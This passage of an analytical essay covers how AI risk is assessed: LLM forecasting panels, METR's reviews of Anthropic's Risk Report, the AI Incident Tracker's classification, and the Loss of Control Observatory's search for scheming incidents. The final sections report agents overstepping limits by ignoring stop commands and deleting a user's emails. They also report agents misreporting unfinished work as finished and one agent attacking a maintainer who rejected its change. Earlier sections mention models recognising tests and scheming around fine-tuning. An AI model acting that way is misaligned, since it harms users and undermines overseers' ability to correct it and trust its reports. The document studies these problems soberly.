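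To check the approach, Barrett and colleagues gave the panel 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that people had posted after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters. Calibration means that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A forecaster can be well calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones, for instance by giving every event a probability equal to the average rate at which the events happen. The panel did tend to avoid extreme probabilities.

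The panel then estimated how likely eight defeaters from the cyberattack template were to be upheld. It gave seven of them between 62% and 73%, including the objection that developers have a reason to avoid shutdowns (67%). It gave only 19% to the eighth, that models might scheme and get around fine-tuning. When the co-authors repeated the exercise ten times, the answers varied little.

They see this consistency as an advantage because an outsider could reproduce the estimates. That is true, but 50 copies of one model share the same blind spots, which asking again will not reveal. Success on Metaculus is also weak evidence about questions like these, because Metaculus can eventually check whether an event happened, while people may never agree on whether evaluators biased a test under pressure.

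GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024, and language models have improved greatly since, so the experiment is a poor guide to how well a current model would do. But a stronger model would not remove the problem of shared blind spots, and a developer should not ask a model to estimate the chance that it is scheming. The co-authors expected human experts to remain on such panels for now, perhaps with help from AI.

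### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has since faced the kind of outside challenge the paper recommends. The report argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend). The argument has eight main claims, several with supporting claims of their own, so it looks a lot like a safety case. One claim is that Anthropic's threat modelling is sufficient, and Mylius would want to see a systematic search behind it.

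Another claim is that severe misalignment running through a model's behaviour, and unknown to Anthropic, is "very unlikely". It has four lines of support: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of their alignment. Each line alone justifies only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Unlike in the seven-day example, extra support raises confidence here, but only if the four lines don't fail together. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If so, the results for current and earlier models could be misleading for the same reason.

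METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

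So the reviewers accepted the conclusion without accepting much of the argument. A single confidence figure would have hidden this gap, which matters because the reviewers' reason for reassurance will weaken as models improve. In the 2025 paper, Joshua Krook and the other co-authors sensibly recommend showing executives separate ratings for the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument and the extent of expert agreement, alongside any number. With these ratings, going by METR's account, Anthropic's executives would have seen agreement about the present risk and a poor rating for the argument.

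Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and they changed none of their conclusions. The internal version contained examples, missing from the public one, that led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

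METR had more access for a separate assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

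The researcher Ajeya Cotra had warned of this difficulty in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She argued that it was premature to talk of auditing safety cases while companies did not make standardised claims that others could cleanly verify or falsify, and that safety standards could not develop on the basis of opaque judgement. METR's access allowed it to challenge Anthropic's argument with evidence that no other outsider had, so anyone who wants to challenge METR's conclusions has to do so without most of that evidence.

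## Classifying AI incidents and searching for new ones

Anyone can study publicly known AI failures without the developer's permission. The AI Incident Database, which the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains, has collected reports of them for years. Its editors define an incident as an alleged harm or near-harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. Contributors send in reports, mostly news articles, and the editors group all reports of the same event under one incident.

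Journalists describe AI incidents in different ways, so a reader can look up a particular scam or car crash but can't easily tell whether scams are growing faster than crashes. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, Mylius's attempt to fix this, labels every incident under the same scheme so that anyone can count and compare them. Arcola AI, which Mylius founded, supplies the classification pipeline, and the MIT group publishes the results.

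### How the Tracker classifies an incident

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, April 2025) described the first version as a proof of concept. Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet reads all the reports of an incident, summarises them, lists the harms, and labels the cause and the type of risk. In a separate request, the model rates the severity of each harm using only the list of harms, because Mylius found that commentary in the original articles contributed to wrong ratings. The model also gives a short reason for each decision so that a person can trace a mistake. Dashboards show the totals by year, cause, risk or severity.

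The labels for cause and risk come from two taxonomies in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of AI risks that researchers had described elsewhere. The causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system was the main cause, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy has seven domains:

1. Discrimination and toxicity
2. Privacy and security
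3. Misinformation
4. Malicious actors and misuse
5. Human-computer interaction
6. Socioeconomic and environmental harms
7. AI system safety, failures and limitations

Each domain has subdomains, some of which cover more than their names suggest. According to the AI Incident Database, "fraud, scams and targeted manipulation" also includes plagiarism, blackmail and humiliating sexual imagery.

The 2025 version had ten categories of harm for rating severity, such as physical harm, financial loss and privacy infringement, and the current version has 13. Mylius does not treat a given score as equally bad in every category, so giving a financial loss and an injury the same rating does not necessarily mean they were equally bad.

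In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety operator was looking at a phone. The table shows how the published label definitions apply to this crash, though the Tracker's own labels may differ.

| Field | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause | AI | The driving system did not avoid the pedestrian. Someone who put more weight on the distracted operator could choose "human". |
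| Intent | Unintentional | Nobody meant to cause a crash. |
| Timing | Pre-deployment, read strictly | In the taxonomy, deployment means use by end users, and only the developer was using this car. Many people would still call a car on a public road deployed. |
| Domain | AI system safety, failures and limitations | The system failed at the task it was built for. |
| Subdomain | Lack of capability or robustness | It did not perform reliably in real traffic. |
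| Severity | High for physical harm | A person died. |

Two of the six labels are debatable, even though investigators studied this crash closely. Most incidents are less well documented. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 incidents, concluded that some uncertainty about cause, severity and the extent of harm is unavoidable.

### Findings from successive versions

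The Tracker has grown with the database, which held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. By November 2026 the Tracker covered 1,600. Two older, undated sets of results show how the mix of incidents was changing. The first covers 988 incidents, and the second, in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Classification Overview*, covers about 1,200, which suggests it dates from around autumn 2025.

| Label | 988 incidents | About 1,200 incidents |
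|---|---|---|
| Caused intentionally | 42% | 51% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 29% | 35% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 20% | 27% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 26% | 22% |

Malicious actors accounted for 57% of the incidents from 2025 in the second set, far above their share of the whole database.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the share of incidents involving fraud and manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share caused intentionally. Systems for generating video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents. The share caused by a lack of capability or robustness has fallen.

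That last finding doesn't show that AI systems have become more reliable, because the share of capability failures can fall while their number stays the same. For example, if the database gained 100 capability failures in each of two years, but deepfake scams raised its total intake from 300 incidents to 600, the share of capability failures would fall from a third to a sixth.

Some findings have also changed between versions. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's earlier *Timeline* listed a rise in fraud and a clear yearly rise in false or misleading information, but the current list of findings leaves out the latter. New incidents or revised labels could explain the change, so anyone citing a trend from the Tracker should give the version's date.

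### Checking the labels against human judgement

Mylius's spot-checks in 2025 suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from the one a human would give. A few ratings were much further off, sometimes because the original reports were sparse or inconsistent.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a more formal check. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately classified ten incidents, then discussed their differences and agreed on labels. The team compared eight language models' classifications with those labels. For ratings on a scale, it used a score on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

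The two reviewers' agreement with each other on severity was only 0.31, which is "fair" on the standard interpretation. Charts of severe incidents therefore need particular caution, because it is unclear what a correct rating would be. The models did worst on the risk levels in the EU's AI Act, where four of the eight agreed with the reviewers less than would be expected by chance. After the team clarified the instructions, one model, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with the reviewers at least as closely as they agreed with each other on every taxonomy.

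This is encouraging, but the test was lenient. The team compared the reviewers with each other but compared the models with the agreed labels. If two people are each right 80% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, both will be right on only 64% of incidents, and they will rarely agree on the others. A model that was right 70% of the time could beat that score while being less accurate than either person. The team also tested its instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to rewrite them. The Tracker's main page still carries a warning that nobody has completed a systematic validation. The team plans a larger study that holds some incidents back. Ideally, someone other than Arcola AI and the MIT group would run it, since both have an interest in the result.

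### Why more reports need not mean more danger

Even perfect labels would describe only the incidents that reach the database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved and make the incident public, and then a contributor has to submit it. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), which Mylius co-wrote, reports that 123 named contributors had made 84% of all submissions. If a few of them became interested in deepfakes, recorded deepfake incidents could surge even if the actual number hadn't changed. Dramatic events in English-speaking countries are also much more likely to be recorded than slow or diffuse harms, such as a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes.

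The entries also vary widely in scale. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for incidents in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two from 2024 and 12 from 2025. Two of the 2025 entries summarised problems affecting thousands of people, and these accounted for almost all the estimated harm.

To estimate risk from incident counts, Mengesha and colleagues ask analysts to start with a question in a fixed form: how many harmful events happen in a given period among a certain group exposed to a certain opportunity for harm? The analyst then estimates the harm and the exposure in two periods and compares how fast each has grown.

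Self-driving cars show how the number of reported incidents can rise while the rate falls. Companies in the United States must report certain crashes to the federal regulator, and the number of reports rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. The estimated distance driven rose faster, from 57 million miles to 187 million, so the rate fell from about 9.4 crashes per million miles to about 5.4. The 2025 mileage is partly extrapolated, but the rate would have risen only if the true mileage were below about 108 million.

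Nobody has comparable figures for the kind of incident that now dominates the Tracker. When Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on investment scams that use deepfakes, they found signs that losses were rising but no reliable estimate of how many people the scammers had approached. They classed the trend as "unclassifiable". They thought it more likely than not that attempts were growing faster than successful scams, which would mean each attempt was becoming less likely to work. The Tracker's finding that fraud is a growing share of reports is compatible with attempts becoming either less or more likely to work.

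Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the database more directly in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision, so the researchers compared those records with the database's self-driving incidents from 2019 to early 2025. The monthly figures had a correlation of 0.123, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Allowing for late reporting barely improved the match. Part of the mismatch may arise because the database also includes crashes outside California and crashes of Teslas under human supervision. Even so, anyone relying on the database alone would have missed most of the changes in the official record.

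Mylius also co-authored this study. He and his colleagues conclude that experts who know how people use a technology should interpret the incident data, rather than a statistical model alone. They point to a blog post in which the AI Incident Database called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a *Guardian* headline described this as the finding of a study.

### The Loss of Control Observatory

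News reports are an especially poor source for incidents like a coding agent ignoring an instruction and then misreporting what it did. The user may lose an afternoon's work, but few journalists will write about it. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, used funding from the UK's AI Security Institute to build the Loss of Control Observatory to find such cases.

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) reported the first results in *Scheming in the wild*. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals that differ from what the developer or user intended. They also count "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be only covert or only misaligned, so an agent that openly disregards an instruction can qualify.

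The researchers searched the social network X for posts that mentioned AI together with either a word suggesting scheming or an expression of alarm. Each post also had to contain an image or a link to a shared conversation, so that they could see what the AI system had written. Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026 they collected 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, which left 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to assume an ordinary error when in doubt, then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence, and 895 posts scored at least 5. After merging posts about the same event and removing experiments, the researchers had 698 incidents.

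A score of 5 is a fairly low threshold. It means scheming or related behaviour looks more likely than an ordinary explanation, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or there are doubts about credibility. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5. Only 30 scored 7 or more, the level at which the evidence should concern a sceptical expert, and none scored 9. The total is therefore not a count of proven cases of scheming.

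To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts and agreed with each other at 0.70, on the same kind of scale as in the Tracker's pilot. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with their combined judgement at 0.77. That comparison is lenient in the same way, and the researchers chose this model because it did best of nine models on those same posts. Still, the result suggests that the model applied the scoring guide much as a person would.

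The highest-scoring incident involved an AI agent that proposed a change to a widely used software library. When the volunteer in charge rejected it, the agent published a blog post attacking him. The agent's owner later shared its instructions, which included no explicit request for such an attack. In other cases, agents deleted a user's emails after the user told them to stop, or claimed to have finished work they had not done. An analyst using STPA could take the email deletions as evidence that a stop command may fail, even without knowing how often it does.

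Most of the harm was minor or reversible, and the worst losses are some of the least convincing examples of scheming. One coding agent misunderstood a request to clear temporary files and erased an entire drive, including years of photographs. Incompetence explains this at least as well as a hidden goal does. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that the same is true of the severe cases in general, and they call telling scheming from malfunction perhaps their most fundamental problem of interpretation.

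Several other cases rely on what an agent wrote when a user accused it of deception. This is weak evidence because language models often go along with a user's suggestion and can invent reasons for what they did. The researchers similarly warn that the reasoning a model writes out before it acts may not reflect how it reached its decision. Users can also fake screenshots, and the scoring only partly guards against this.

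### The fivefold increase

The researchers found a 4.9-fold rise in monthly incidents and compared it with two measures of how much people were posting.

| | 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 9 February to 12 March 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming-related incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Posts reacting negatively to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |

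If incidents had grown only as fast as the screened posts, there would have been about 112 in the final month. More discussion therefore doesn't fully explain the rise, and the statistical tests make chance a very unlikely explanation. But users might have started to post better evidence, in which case more of their complaints would count as incidents.

They had also started to use AI differently. Developers released several new agents and agent tools during those five months, and an agent with access to someone's files can do things that a chatbot cannot. If people gave agents five times as many tasks, incidents could rise fivefold without each task becoming riskier. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say their method cannot separate these explanations or reliably track changes in models' propensity to scheme.

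X is also an unusual sample of AI users. Many of its users work in technology, so coding agents are probably overrepresented, and employees bound by confidentiality may post nothing. The researchers think the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than their count, which is plausible but doesn't help establish the trend.

Later figures suggest that the trend has been uneven. In August, The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reported that the Observatory had recorded more than 300 incidents in July, almost double the number in June, which implies more than 150 in June. If the Observatory was still counting in the same way, incidents roughly halved between the month ending in mid-March and June, then rose again in July. A monthly jump is therefore a good reason to examine the individual cases but a poor basis for a forecast.

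The Observatory doesn't have a count of the times an AI system could have schemed but didn't. *We should start looking for scheming in the wild*, an earlier proposal on the Alignment Forum, suggested looking through records of real use and calculating the fraction that involve scheming. Developers hold most of those records. A developer that checked a random sample of its agents' sessions each month, using the same definition of scheming, could tell whether scheming was becoming more common per session or people were using agents more. The Observatory has called on AI companies to monitor and disclose serious loss-of-control incidents. For the disclosures to settle this question, companies would also have to publish how many sessions they checked.
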